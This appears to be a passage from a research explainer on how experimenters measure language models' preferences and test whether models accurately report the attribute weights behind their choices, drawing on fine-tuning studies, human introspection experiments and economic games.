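| Delegation | A claim by the assistant about itself | Guesses about the sister, and ideas about how to choose responsibly | Predicting what the model will choose for users |
| Prediction | Any need for the model to have a preference | Beliefs about buyers | None of the three alone, but it gives a comparison for the other framings |

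First-person choice is the natural way to look for native preferences, but condos are a poor subject for it. The model has to imagine living somewhere, and it may do this by imagining an ordinary person with a family and furniture. In that case, the prompt works like a role framing with an unnamed character. Tasks are a better subject because a model actually performs them. A commenter on Nottingham's review guessed that a model's strong preferences would be more like avoiding repetitive work or corrupted text than like human values such as privacy or respect.

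**Role framing** has the model choose for a character who can have preferences, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Anthropic points out that continuing a story requires modelling its implicit author as well as its characters, so the choice may depend on both. The model might reason from what a Scottish nobleman would be used to or from what a comic writer would have Macbeth do, or it might fall back on its own preference.

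When their models chose for characters who had not appeared in the fine-tuning, Plunkett and colleagues said the choices reflected "native beliefs" about, for example, which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. These beliefs interfere little with a test of whether a model can describe how it chooses, provided the experimenter has replaced them with random weights. Atkinson and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning on preferences, all but the smallest of their models gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. They suggest that the models used the same common sense to choose and to report.

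**Delegation framing** is closest to how people use models, since assistants ordinarily choose things for users, so it is the best of the four for predicting what a shopping agent will buy. It could also give some evidence about native preferences, because the sister hasn't said what she wants. The experimenter can control how much the prompt says about her tastes. If it adds that she loves high ceilings, the choice mostly tests whether the model follows instructions. If it adds nothing, a helpful model has good reason to guess what most people like, which makes the task one of prediction.

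A model choosing for a client may also favour the option that is easiest to justify. It might choose the larger condo because floor area affects resale value, or because the client is unlikely to complain about an extra room. A human agent could choose it for the same reasons while personally preferring high ceilings.

Under **prediction framing**, the question can have a right answer, because someone could check what buyers do. This makes prediction the least personal of the four framings and therefore a useful control. If a model predicts that a typical buyer would choose A, and also chooses A for the sister and as Macbeth, its beliefs about buyers are enough to explain all three answers. If it predicts A for buyers but repeatedly picks B for the sister, something else must be affecting the choice. That could be a liking for high ceilings or a belief about the kind of person whose sibling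 asks a chatbot for help. The experimenter would have to vary the client to find out which.

### Peter and Kate

Gu, Wang and Han's study of stated and revealed preferences shows the risk of treating a choice a model makes in a role as the model's own. Asked a general question about looks and money, GPT-4.1 answered that people put looks first. When playing Peter, it chose Flora, who was better-looking, over Veronica, who was better paid. In another prompt it played Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, and chose David, who was better paid, over Jason, who was better-looking. Gu and colleagues counted Kate's choice as a departure from the model's stated preference and attributed it to a gender stereotype.

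A model with no preference about partners could give all three of these answers. Suppose it believes that most men put looks first and most women put income first. The general question is about "people", so the model has to give one answer for a mixed group. If it answers yes, Kate's choice is scored as inconsistent, and if it answers no, Peter's is, even though the model has applied the same beliefs throughout. Those beliefs may well be a stereotype that developers should know about, but they are beliefs about men and women, not the model's own preference about partners.

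Nottingham says little about why she objects to telling the model that it is Peter, but the objection seems right if the aim is to find the model's own preferences, because the prompt has the model imitate Peter and predict what he would want.

Removing the character Peter wouldn't answer Wang and colleagues' objection that the cases were hypothetical. Another of Gu and colleagues' prompts has no character and offers "you" a choice between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, but the model has no reason to expect any money. An experimenter could instead keep Peter but make the choice real, by telling the model that it is Peter, having it choose between two tasks and then making it do the one it picked. The choice would have a consequence, but it might still reflect Peter's preferences rather than the model's.

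The study's design has strengths, though. The prompts usually change one factor at a time. The Peter and Kate versions both list the better-paid partner first, so the order of the options can't explain the switch, although the partners' names and genders also change when Kate replaces Peter. Gu and colleagues also asked each general question in 11 wordings to reduce the influence of any one phrasing.

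Gu and colleagues also got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose in concrete scenarios, although it stayed neutral in 84 percent of its replies to their general questions, even when the prompts demanded a choice. Because of these neutral replies, they had to leave the model out of their comparison. Plunkett and colleagues hoped to get a similar advantage from characters. Gu and colleagues' result doesn't show that the role was responsible, because the scenarios were also more specific and some had no named character.

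In one such case, a colleague who contributes 5 percent less than others insists on equal bonuses, and the model has to choose an explanation for his demand. GPT-4.1 answered that he wants to maximize his pay. When the prompt said that "you" contribute 5 percent less, the model instead answered that performance is hard to measure. Gu and colleagues interpret this as self-justification, which it might be, but the model could also be predicting how a person in that position would defend the demand.

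The study is better evidence about whether a model can describe how it chooses. When Gu and colleagues asked GPT to justify choosing David for Kate, it answered that she might value compatibility and long-term stability, and it didn't mention gender. But Peter has the same looks and income as Kate, so compatibility should have favoured Veronica for him just as much. The explanation leaves out whatever made the two choices differ, whether GPT was expressing its own preference or a belief about Kate.

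## Running the experiment and estimating the weights

An experimenter who gives a model a known preference can check the model's account of that preference more directly than Gu and colleagues could check GPT's explanation of Kate's choice.

Betley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tell me about yourself* with broad tendencies such as seeking or avoiding risk. They fine-tuned models on examples of the behaviour, then asked the models about it without hinting at the answer in the prompt. Plunkett and colleagues, who built on this work, say the models reported their new tendencies with significant accuracy. According to a proposal on the research fundraising site Manifund, models in the same work also correctly reported that fine-tuning had taught them to write insecure code.

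The training examples in such an experiment show a behaviour without describing it. For example, a model might be trained on hundreds of questions to choose a coin toss for $100 over a guaranteed $50, with no example containing the words "I like risk". If it later describes itself as bold, it can't have copied that description from the examples. Plunkett and colleagues give two possible explanations, and their experiment rules out neither: the model may have some access to its tendency, or the training that taught it to gamble may also have taught it to call itself a gambler.

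A single tendency is also easy to guess. A model that has to choose between "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" will be right half the time by luck. Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could report exact quantities, so they asked for five numbers for each of 100 characters. These are much harder to guess, because even if a model only had to classify each of the five attributes as counting for or against an option, there would be 32 possible answers for each character.

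### Instilling the weights

Each character in the experiment chooses between products of one kind. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Plunkett and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate the characters, products and attributes, and made small corrections by hand.

To rule out common-sense guesses, the researchers then drew a target weight for each attribute at random, with every value from −100 to +100 equally likely. They kept the resulting 500 weights fixed for the rest of the experiment.

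To produce the training examples, the researchers generated pairs of options and scored each option with a weighted sum, as in the earlier two-attribute example but with five attributes. The character chooses the option with the higher score. Fifty choices per character gave 5,000 examples, which they used to fine-tune both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024.

Each training prompt opened with the label "[DECISION TASK]", listed the two options and told the model to respond only with "A" or "B". For Jason Bourne's vacuum systems, the list gave the suction power, noise level, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration efficiency of each. The one-letter answer leaves no room for a reason, and no training example states a weight, so a model that later reports a weight can't be repeating something it read in those examples.

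### One choice worked through

In this invented example, Macbeth's target weights are 80 for floor area, −30 for ceiling height, 50 for natural light, −60 for walkability and 10 for quiet. He wants a large, bright condo, preferably with low ceilings and far from any shops.

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 72 | 32 |
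| Ceiling height | −30 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −15 | −18 |
| Natural light | 50 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 40 |
| Walkability | −60 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −42 | −18 |
| Quiet | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | | **29** | **41** |

Macbeth chooses condo B, so the correct answer in the training example is "B". Although A is much larger and area has the largest weight, he prefers B because it is brighter and less walkable.

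This pair helps distinguish the new preference from common sense, because most buyers like high ceilings and a walkable neighbourhood. With +30 and +60 instead of −30 and −60, A would score 143 and B 113, so a model that still relied on what buyers usually want would answer "A".

### Estimating the weights from new choices

A model fine-tuned on Macbeth's choices may learn only some of his weights, or keep part of an earlier leaning towards high ceilings. To check, Plunkett and colleagues gave each model 50 new pairs for each character, since a model could get the old pairs right by remembering the answers. They put each pair in a separate context window, so that one choice couldn't influence the next, and set the models to give their most probable answer.

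For each attribute they calculated the difference between the two options as a share of the whole range:

*d*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the raw values for options A and B, and maxᵢ and minᵢ are the highest and lowest values on offer. If suction power ranged from 500 to 1,000 air watts, and vacuum system A had 597 and B had 926, the difference would be −329/500, or about −0.66. Dividing by the range puts air watts and decibels on the same scale.

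They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a choice between two options to several measurements:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄ + β₅*d*₅.

When *z* is 0, the two options are equally likely to be chosen, and when *z* is 2, the probability of choosing A is about 88 percent. The learned weights are β₁ to β₅. The constant β₀ accounts for any general tendency to choose whichever option is labelled A.

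In the condo example, the five differences are 0.5, −0.1, −0.6, 0.4 and −0.1. Multiplying each by its target weight and adding the results gives −12, or 29 minus 41. The choice of B shows only that this sum is negative, so estimating the five weights accurately takes many pairs.

If a model applied its weights without a single mistake, the regression could not determine how large they were. Doubling every weight changes no choice, but it raises the probability that the regression assigns to each one, so the fit would keep improving as the weights grew without limit. Plunkett and colleagues prevented this with a prior, a starting assumption that each weight is probably close to zero. As a result, the learned weights are on a different scale from the targets. The researchers compared the two sets by correlation, which doesn't depend on scale.

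With an open model, an experimenter can learn more from each choice. Atkinson and colleagues recorded the probability their models gave each letter. A model that gives "A" a probability of 98 percent has a clearer preference than one that gives it 52 percent, though both would answer "A". The researchers estimated the five weights from only 16 decisions per character.

### Asking for the weights

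To collect the reports, Plunkett and colleagues showed each model ten more pairs for every character. The prompt began with "[INTROSPECTION TASK]", and in it they asked the model "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions", on a scale from −100 to 100. They told the model to answer with the five attribute names and a number for each, and added "Do not report your decision itself."

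The researchers included a pair of options to put the model in a decision-making mindset, which they hoped would make the weights easier to report. But if the model had written down its choice first, it could have reasoned backwards from it, for example by inferring from its choice of the darker condo that it didn't care about light. They ruled this out by forbidding the model to state a decision and by using a fresh context window for every report, so that it couldn't see its earlier choices. Averaging ten reports gave a steadier estimate than using one.

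The researchers compared the average with the learned weights rather than the targets. If they set a target weight of 80 for area but the model chooses as though the weight were 40, an accurate report would be 40.

Suppose the model in the condo example has learned its weights exactly, and reports 60 for area, 40 for ceiling height, 10 for light, −30 for walkability and 50 for quiet. To find the correlation, we first subtract the average from each list, which is 10 for the true weights and 26 for the reported ones. Multiplying the two remainders for each attribute and adding up gives 5,100. The squared remainders add up to 13,000 for the true weights and 5,320 for the reported ones, so

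*r* = 5,100 / √(13,000 × 5,320) ≈ 0.61.

Although this sounds fairly good, the reported weight for high ceilings is positive when the model's choices show it should be negative, and the reported weight for quiet is much too large. Someone who used the reported weights to predict the choice would score condo A at 75 and condo B at 72, and would wrongly predict that the model chooses A. Over many random pairs, the reported weights would predict the same choice as the true weights about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

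Correlation can also miss errors in sign. Adding 40 to all five reported numbers would leave it at 0.61, but the report would then have the wrong sign for walkability as well. An experimenter who cares whether the model wants or avoids something should count sign errors separately.

Another difficulty is that a weight depends on the range of values on offer. If ceilings run from 2.4 to 3 metres and height has a weight of −30, the same dislike would have a weight of −60 on a range from 2.4 to 3.6 metres. The prompt lists two options without giving the ranges, so the model has to get them from its training examples or guess. A model could therefore report an inaccurate weight because it used the wrong range, even if its estimate of how much a metre of ceiling matters was accurate.

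### What the two models reported

Plunkett and colleagues report these correlations in the May 2025 version of the paper. Under their statistical model, each range in brackets has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with learned weights | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) |
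| Untuned model's reports with the tuned model's learned weights | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |
| Reported with learned weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.80) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81) |
| New characters: reported weights with weights inferred from choices, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters: the same, after that training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

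Both models learned the weights well. Some of the shortfall from 1 must come from measurement error, since 50 choices give only approximate estimates of five weights.

The reports are clearly better than chance but far from exact. GPT-4o's reported weights account for about 29 percent of the variation in its learned weights (the square of the correlation). Someone with only the report could predict about 68 percent of the model's choices, by the same rough calculation as in the condo example.

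The untuned models show how much of this result common sense could explain. They answered the same questions without having learned any of the characters' preferences, so they could draw only on background knowledge. Their reports were almost unrelated to the tuned models' weights. GPT-4o's figure was 0.10, and the true value is probably slightly above zero, perhaps because the tuned version kept a little of its earlier common sense about buyers. But 0.10 is too small to explain 0.54.

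In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) find the current evidence for introspection in language models insufficient, but they say this experiment has strong controls against models working out the answer from the prompt. Like Plunkett and colleagues, they add that the models might be reciting stored self-knowledge.

### Training the models to report more accurately

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models a second time on examples of correct reports, one for each of 50 characters, and tested them on the other 50. They swapped the halves, repeated the process, and averaged the results. This training raised the correlation by about 0.2 for both models.

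The researchers used the target weights as the correct answers, although the learned weights would have been more accurate. A model's departures from its targets probably come from common sense, such as a lingering preference for large condos. The researchers wanted to rule out the possibility that training a model to report these departures would only teach it to put more common sense into its answers.

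One character's weights can't be inferred from another's, so a model that has seen the correct report for Thor's refrigerators still can't guess how Macbeth weighs ceilings. When its reports about Macbeth improve, the information must come from the first round of fine-tuning, so the model already had it when it gave the earlier, worse reports. The second round may have taught the models to use that information, or only to accept that Macbeth could prefer a dark condo. Blandfort and Pawar, however, found little usable self-knowledge about behaviour such as giving in to the user.

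For the last test, the researchers made up 100 new characters with new kinds of product and did not train the models on these characters' preferences. Each model made 100 choices per character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights it was already using. Before the second round of fine-tuning, the correlation between the model's reports and these weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Afterwards it was 0.71 and 0.70, though none of the fine-tuning examples in that round concerned these characters.

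Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improved the models' ability to explain their decisions in general, at least when they choose by weighing attributes. This result is weaker than the others because the weights were no longer random, so a model could use the same beliefs about a character both to choose and to report. The training may have made the model use those beliefs more consistently, or made it better at expressing them on a scale from −100 to 100. An experimenter could test this by asking a different model to guess the new characters' weights.

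### How accurately people report their weights

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on people. Adam Morris worked on both studies, and according to the proposal on Manifund, the model experiment's method of measuring accuracy came from his work on people.

Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films, with nine attributes for each option. Afterwards they reported how much they had cared about each attribute and in which direction. In the film study they had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The researchers estimated each person's weights from the choices and correlated them with that person's report. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. The correlations for homes were much higher than the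 0.44 that 147 decision scientists predicted on average.

Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation observed in people, and conclude that trained models report their weights about as accurately as people do. But the second study of homes reached 0.86. Also, Morris and colleagues computed a correlation for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled all 500 weights from 100 characters. About half the participants in the studies of homes chose by a single attribute, and most of these scored close to 1 just by naming it.

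Morris and colleagues also ran a single regression on everyone's weights together, which is closer to the calculation for the models. It gave standardised slopes, which are comparable to correlations, of 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. By this standard, the models began at about the human level for films. After training on accurate reports, they matched the higher of the two human results for homes (0.74).

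The comparison is still uneven. People reported their weights after making 100 choices, whereas the models reported theirs with no choices in their context. On the other hand, nobody trained the people on examples of correct reports.

Morris and colleagues paid other participants to study one person's 100 choices and state that person's weights, to test how much people could learn from watching choices alone. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below that of the people who had made the choices. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't see. Morris and colleagues think this is plausibly introspection but accept that it could be other private knowledge, such as a memory of choosing homes in the past.

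### What can go wrong

Many problems in this kind of experiment can be mistaken for a failure of self-knowledge. The easiest to notice is an invalid report, in which the model omits an attribute, invents one or writes a paragraph where the prompt asked for numbers. Plunkett and colleagues dropped such reports. Atkinson and colleagues dropped any report whose names didn't exactly match the five attributes, and they started each answer for the model with an opening bracket and quotation mark to keep it to the format. Dropping a few reports is reasonable, but if a model gives valid reports for only 40 of 100 characters, those may be the characters it knows best, which would make the correlation too high. Experimenters should publish the number of dropped reports alongside the result.

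A low correlation between reports and choices may also mean that the model never properly learned the weights. Its choices could then be erratic, leaving no stable preference to report, so researchers have to compare the learned weights with the target weights first. A model can pass that check and still report its preferences poorly. At one point in training, one of Atkinson and colleagues' models made choices that correlated with the targets at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Two smaller models chose well but tended to report the opposite of what they chose, which the researchers can't yet explain.

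Common-sense guessing, by contrast, makes a model look more self-aware than it is. Random weights guard against this only to the extent that the model learns them. If tuning fails to instill half of Macbeth's preferences, the model may still favor high ceilings and correctly report this. An untuned copy would then give much the same report, so its answers would correlate with the tuned model's learned weights. An experimenter can also separately examine the random weights that go against common sense, such as a negative weight on natural light. If the reports are accurate only where the target weights match what buyers want, the model is probably guessing.

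The simplest check for the position effects that Wang and colleagues found is to ask every question twice, swapping the condos the second time. A model that answers "A" both times has chosen by position. Freedman and Toni (2026) did this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* when they studied choices between drugs, policies and software. They showed each pair with the labels both ways round and the attributes listed in two orders.

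If the options are in random order, a bias towards answering "A" mostly adds noise to the estimated weights, and a constant in the regression can account for it. The bias does more damage when an option's position is correlated with its content. For example, if the larger condo is always listed first, a model with this bias will seem to strongly prefer larger condos. If its self-report also states that preference, the self-report will look accurate.

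### When the choices don't follow a weighted sum

All of these estimates assume that the model adds up weighted attributes. People often don't. Morris and colleagues found that a weighted sum was the best description for only 40 percent of their participants. The others used shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, giving every attribute they cared about the same weight, or noting which option is ahead on each attribute and ignoring by how much. These rules would treat the two condos as follows:

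| Rule | Condo A | Condo B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighted sum | 29 | 41 | B |
| Floor area only | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |
| Every attribute counts equally, as +1 or −1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | B |
| Full weight of each attribute to the condo that has more of it | 20 | 30 | B |

Three of the four rules lead to B, so this pair can't distinguish between those three. Over many pairs, a logistic regression would capture the area-based rule well by giving the other attributes weights near zero. It would do worse with the last rule, which counts a difference of 0.1 in quiet the same as a difference of 0.6 in light. The fitted weights would be averages that the model doesn't use in any single choice, so its report could look inaccurate even if it described the rule correctly.

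This mismatch should show up when the experimenter uses the fitted weights to predict new choices. Freedman and Toni made such predictions for four families of models that they hadn't fine-tuned, including GPT-5-mini. They described each option by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For a drug, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. A regression fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of its choices on new problems.

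That leaves about a fifth of the choices unexplained, which could be due to a more complicated rule or to inconsistency. An experimenter can test which by asking the same question several times. If the model keeps giving the answer that the weights fail to predict, it is probably following some other rule. If its answers vary, the weights may describe its choices as well as any rule could.

Freedman and Toni also asked the models to name the attribute that mattered most in each choice. The models' answers matched the attribute with the largest influence in the regression 61 percent of the time. This figure is hard to judge. Sometimes only one attribute favors the chosen option, so a model can name it without self-knowledge. But when the regression predicts the wrong option, the attribute with the largest influence favors an option the model rejected, so even an accurate answer will usually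 count as a mismatch.

To check the method, they replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, which shouldn't matter to patients. The models named packaging as the deciding attribute in 0.3 percent of cases, and the regression identified it in 1.6 percent. This makes it less likely that the regression was finding influences that didn't exist.

A weighted sum can fit better than this in other settings. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), it accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the scores that Gemini 2.0 gave to job candidates. Scores aren't directly comparable with choices, because a tiny error can flip a choice between two nearly equal condos but hardly changes a score. Plunkett and colleagues trained their two models on choices that all followed a weighted sum, and the close match between learned and target weights suggests that the models' own choices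 roughly did too. An untuned model has no target weights, so an experimenter has to rely on how well the fitted weights predict choices that weren't used in the fit.

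## Finding out whose preferences the choices show

When an experimenter fine-tunes a model on Macbeth's choices, the experimenter already knows that those choices show Macbeth's preferences. In the worked example, the experimenter gave Macbeth the weight of −30 on ceiling height. Such weights let Plunkett and colleagues test a model's description of itself, but they don't show what the model likes.

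Such training might teach the model that Macbeth wants low ceilings, or that low ceilings are better for everyone. An experimenter could find out which by having the tuned model choose condos as Thor, who chose only refrigerators in training. If the model picks low ceilings for Thor more often than it did before the training, the preference has spread beyond Macbeth.

Nobody assigned any preferences to the characters who were absent from the fine-tuning. Plunkett and colleagues attribute the choices made for them to the model's "native beliefs" about what each character would want. Suppose a model playing Jean Valjean, the former convict in *Les Misérables*, picks plain oats over a sugary cereal. We could read this choice in three ways:

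- The model itself favours oats, and would pick them for anyone who hadn't asked for something else.
- The model picks what it thinks Valjean would want, perhaps because he has been poor and lives simply.
- The model picks what it thinks most adults would want, because the novel has nothing about breakfast cereal.

The phrase "native beliefs" suggests a picture of the character or common sense rather than a preference of the model's own. But the experiment can't separate the three, because each character chose among a different kind of product, so there are no other condo weights to compare with Macbeth's. The design was sensible for testing self-description, but finding out whose preference a choice shows requires a different one.

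### Splitting a weight into parts

All three readings can be partly true of the same choice, so it helps to work with weights, which an experimenter can divide. The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model the same pairs of condos for every character, and estimate a separate set of weights for each.
2. Average each weight over the characters. The average is the shared part, and each character's distance from it is the character-specific part.
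3. Show the model the same pairs again without a character, asking which condo it would rather live in.
4. Do all of this with several other models.

The numbers below are invented. "Other models" stands for the average of several.

| Chooser | Floor area, model X | Floor area, other models | Ceiling height, model X | Ceiling height, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macbeth | 70 | 66 | 50 | 28 |
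| Jean Valjean | 40 | 43 | 10 | −9 |
| Thor | 40 | 41 | 60 | 41 |
| **Shared part (average)** | **50** | **50** | **40** | **20** |
| First person | 54 | 57 | 47 | 24 |

When model X plays Macbeth, it gives ceiling height a weight of 50. We can write this as

50 = 20 (which other models also give) + 20 (particular to model X) + 10 (particular to Macbeth).

For ceiling height, the character-specific parts are almost the same for model X (+10, −30 and +20) as for the other models (+8, −29 and +21). The models seem to make similar assumptions about these three people, and those assumptions have little to do with any model's own preferences.

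The shared part is larger for floor area than for ceiling height in the other models as well as in model X, so the difference is weak evidence that model X itself likes space. The models all learned from much the same writing, in which people pay more for bigger homes. A model with no preference of its own could reach a weight of 50 by assuming that every character would pay more for a bigger home unless the character's story contradicts this. It would probably do the same in the first-person condition.

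The models might also share a real preference, for example because their developers trained them in similar ways. Comparing models can't distinguish a shared preference from common sense, so subtracting what the other models show may remove a real preference, and a remainder of zero doesn't show that a model has none.

For ceiling height, model X has a remainder of 20 for the characters and 23 in the first person. This is the best candidate in the table for a model's own preference, but it might still reflect an unusual belief about buyers. To check, the experimenter can ask every model which condo a typical buyer would choose. If model X predicts that buyers care more about ceiling height than the other models predict, the remainder probably reflects a belief.

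Comparing the sizes of weights across models can mislead, because a regression gives larger weights to a model that chooses more consistently. If the other models were merely more erratic, model X would appear to have stronger preferences about everything. Comparing the ratios between each model's own weights avoids this. Model X gives ceilings 0.8 times the weight of floor area, and the others give them 0.4 times.

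### Playing a part and giving advice

None of the studies covered here carries out all four steps, but several vary one thing at a time. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, varies whether the model acts for itself, in a role or as an adviser. It uses a version of the dictator game in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money and keeps the whole pot if B refuses. A risks nothing by offering zero, so any larger offer suggests some concern for B or for fairness.

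In the first-person prompts, the model was a participant in the game. The third-person prompts described Players A and B and told the model to take the part of Player A. In the adviser prompts, which served as the baseline, the model advised Player A. The researchers ran 120 trials per model and used a regression to estimate how each wording changed the offer. Adding up their estimates gives these approximate offers, as shares of the pot:

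| Model | Advising Player A | First person | Playing Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Moving from first to third person raised the offers of both Mistral Small models considerably, lowered Maverick's and hardly changed Scout's. So these models did not consistently become more or less generous when acting as somebody else. An experimenter who tested Mistral Small 3.1 with only one wording could conclude that it is selfish or that it insists on equality, depending on the wording.

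The low offers from advisers are easier to explain, because a good adviser serves the client and Player A earns most by offering nothing. A model that favours equal shares could still give this advice, just as a generous accountant might help a client pay less tax. So a model's choice for a user may mainly reflect the model's view of an adviser's job.

Switching from first to third person also changes who receives the offer, not only the model's role. In a first-person prompt that the researchers print, the pot must be divided "between us", so the user receives the offer. If models wanted mainly to please the user, they should be most generous when the user is the recipient. Maverick's behavior fits this prediction, but the Mistral Small models offered more to a stranger called Player B.

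As a check, Cook and colleagues also used the pie game, in which Player B chooses which of the two shares to take, so even a selfish Player A does best by dividing the pot equally. The eight models tested offered roughly half under every wording, and the role changed their offers by at most about 4 percentage points. The wording had large effects only in the dictator game, where fairness costs Player A money.

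The researchers also gave each model a fairness weight, α. When Player A keeps more than half and offers a share *p*, the value of the offer to A is

(1 − *p*) − α(1 − 2*p*).

The first term is A's share, and the second is a penalty for the gap between the two shares. Giving away one more percent of the pot lowers A's share by one point and narrows the gap by two, so an equal split is best if α is above 0.5, and keeping everything is best if it is below. The estimate for Mistral Small 3.2 is about 2.3, which fits its offers as Player A, but its offers as an adviser would require a value below 0.5. A single weight for the model does not show this difference between playing and advising.

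Some of the generosity may come from recalled research rather than preference. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by referring to game theory, "where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". But acceptance doesn't matter in this game, because Player A loses nothing if B refuses. Phi 4 seems to have given the usual answer for the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Gemma 3 made a similar mistake in the other direction, explaining that it expected the other player to accept a tiny amount rather than nothing. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice, but these two reasons are hard to explain unless the models were drawing on what they had read about people.

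Cook and colleagues also had models play fictional Americans, using 60 detailed profiles such as a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas. These personas changed the offers less than disguising the game did. By the procedure above, a weight that hardly varies between people has a large shared part. But when the researchers presented the decision as something like a currency exchange, the models moved towards keeping more money for themselves. A general preference for equal payoffs should not have depended on how the decision was presented. It seems more likely that the models had learned how people ought to behave when asked to share.

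### When the client hasn't stated a preference

A client who delegates a decision to a model can't anticipate every trade-off, so the model has to settle some of them itself. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied how models choose when the client hasn't specified an attitude to risk. In June 2026 they tested twelve models on choices between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. Each model had to answer with a single letter.

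One of their illustrations offers portfolio A, with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and portfolio B, with 12 and 20 percent. Buchanan and Foster score each portfolio as

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. With the percentages written as decimals, A is worth 0.05 − 0.0125β and B is worth 0.12 − 0.0544β. The two are equal when β is about 1.67. A chooser who dislikes risk more than that takes A, and anyone else takes B. Many such pairs narrow down β, much as pairs of condos narrow down the weight of floor area.

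All twelve models were averse to risk, but the degree differed between developers. The shared aversion could be common sense, since in most writing about investment, investors must be paid to accept risk. A model that guessed what an unknown client would want should also avoid some risk. The differences between developers are harder to explain this way and more likely to reflect something particular to each model, though one developer may just have trained its models to be more cautious about money. An experimenter could test this by describing the clients, for example as a retired teacher or a 25-year-old with savings, and checking whether the differences between models persist for every client.

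Buchanan and Foster measured the strength of open models' preferences by the gap between the internal scores for "A" and "B", which determine the probability of each answer. They describe this as observing directly what economists can only estimate in people. The gap does measure strength directly, but a model predicting what a typical investor would choose also produces one, so it doesn't show whose preference it is.

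The models ranked the investments consistently. They almost always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and they almost never preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The strength of their preferences was less stable, changing when an option moved to a different position and sometimes when the researchers added a third investment that was worse than both others. This matters for splitting weights between characters, because weights measure strength. If Macbeth's condos appeared in one order and Valjean's in another, the order alone could make the two men's preferences look different.

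### Telling a model that it is a different model

Lehr and colleagues varied which model the system identifies as. In their word-association task, a model writes one of two names after each good or bad word on a list. GPT-4o favoured its own name on its public website, but not through OpenAI's interface for programmers. This is probably because the website adds a hidden instruction telling the model that it is ChatGPT, while the programming interface doesn't. Without that instruction, GPT-4o readily said it was Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude it was.

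This accident let the researchers assign identities at will. The table shows the share of words that each model placed in GPT's or Gemini's favour, averaged over 240 trials per condition.

| Model and comparison | Told its true identity | Told it is the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 90% | 12% |
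| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |

The preference shifted almost completely to the assigned name in every row but the last, where it only weakened. When the researchers told a model that it was Kingo, a model that doesn't exist, it preferred Kingo.

Whether this preference counts as shared depends on how the experimenter describes the options. The weight on "being GPT" changes sign with the assigned identity, so it has almost no shared part, but the weight on "being the same as the chooser" is strongly positive under nearly every identity, so its shared part is large. The same could happen with condos if Macbeth and Valjean put different weights on floor area because the model gives each of them a home that fits his household. An experimenter who recorded only square metres would find a difference between the characters but miss the rule that produced it.

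Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't just playing a role. When they added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, Gemini's preference for its assigned identity stayed the same and GPT's weakened only slightly. This is weak evidence, because a model could be playing a character who tries to be neutral and fails, as people often do. In a better test, they assigned no identity and replaced the names with pronouns. The models still paired "me" with good words, so they favoured themselves even without an assigned role. But people also write more kindly about themselves than about others, so the models may have learned that anyone who says "I" tends to do this. The researchers found the same pattern with assigned identities in four more families of models, which fits that explanation.

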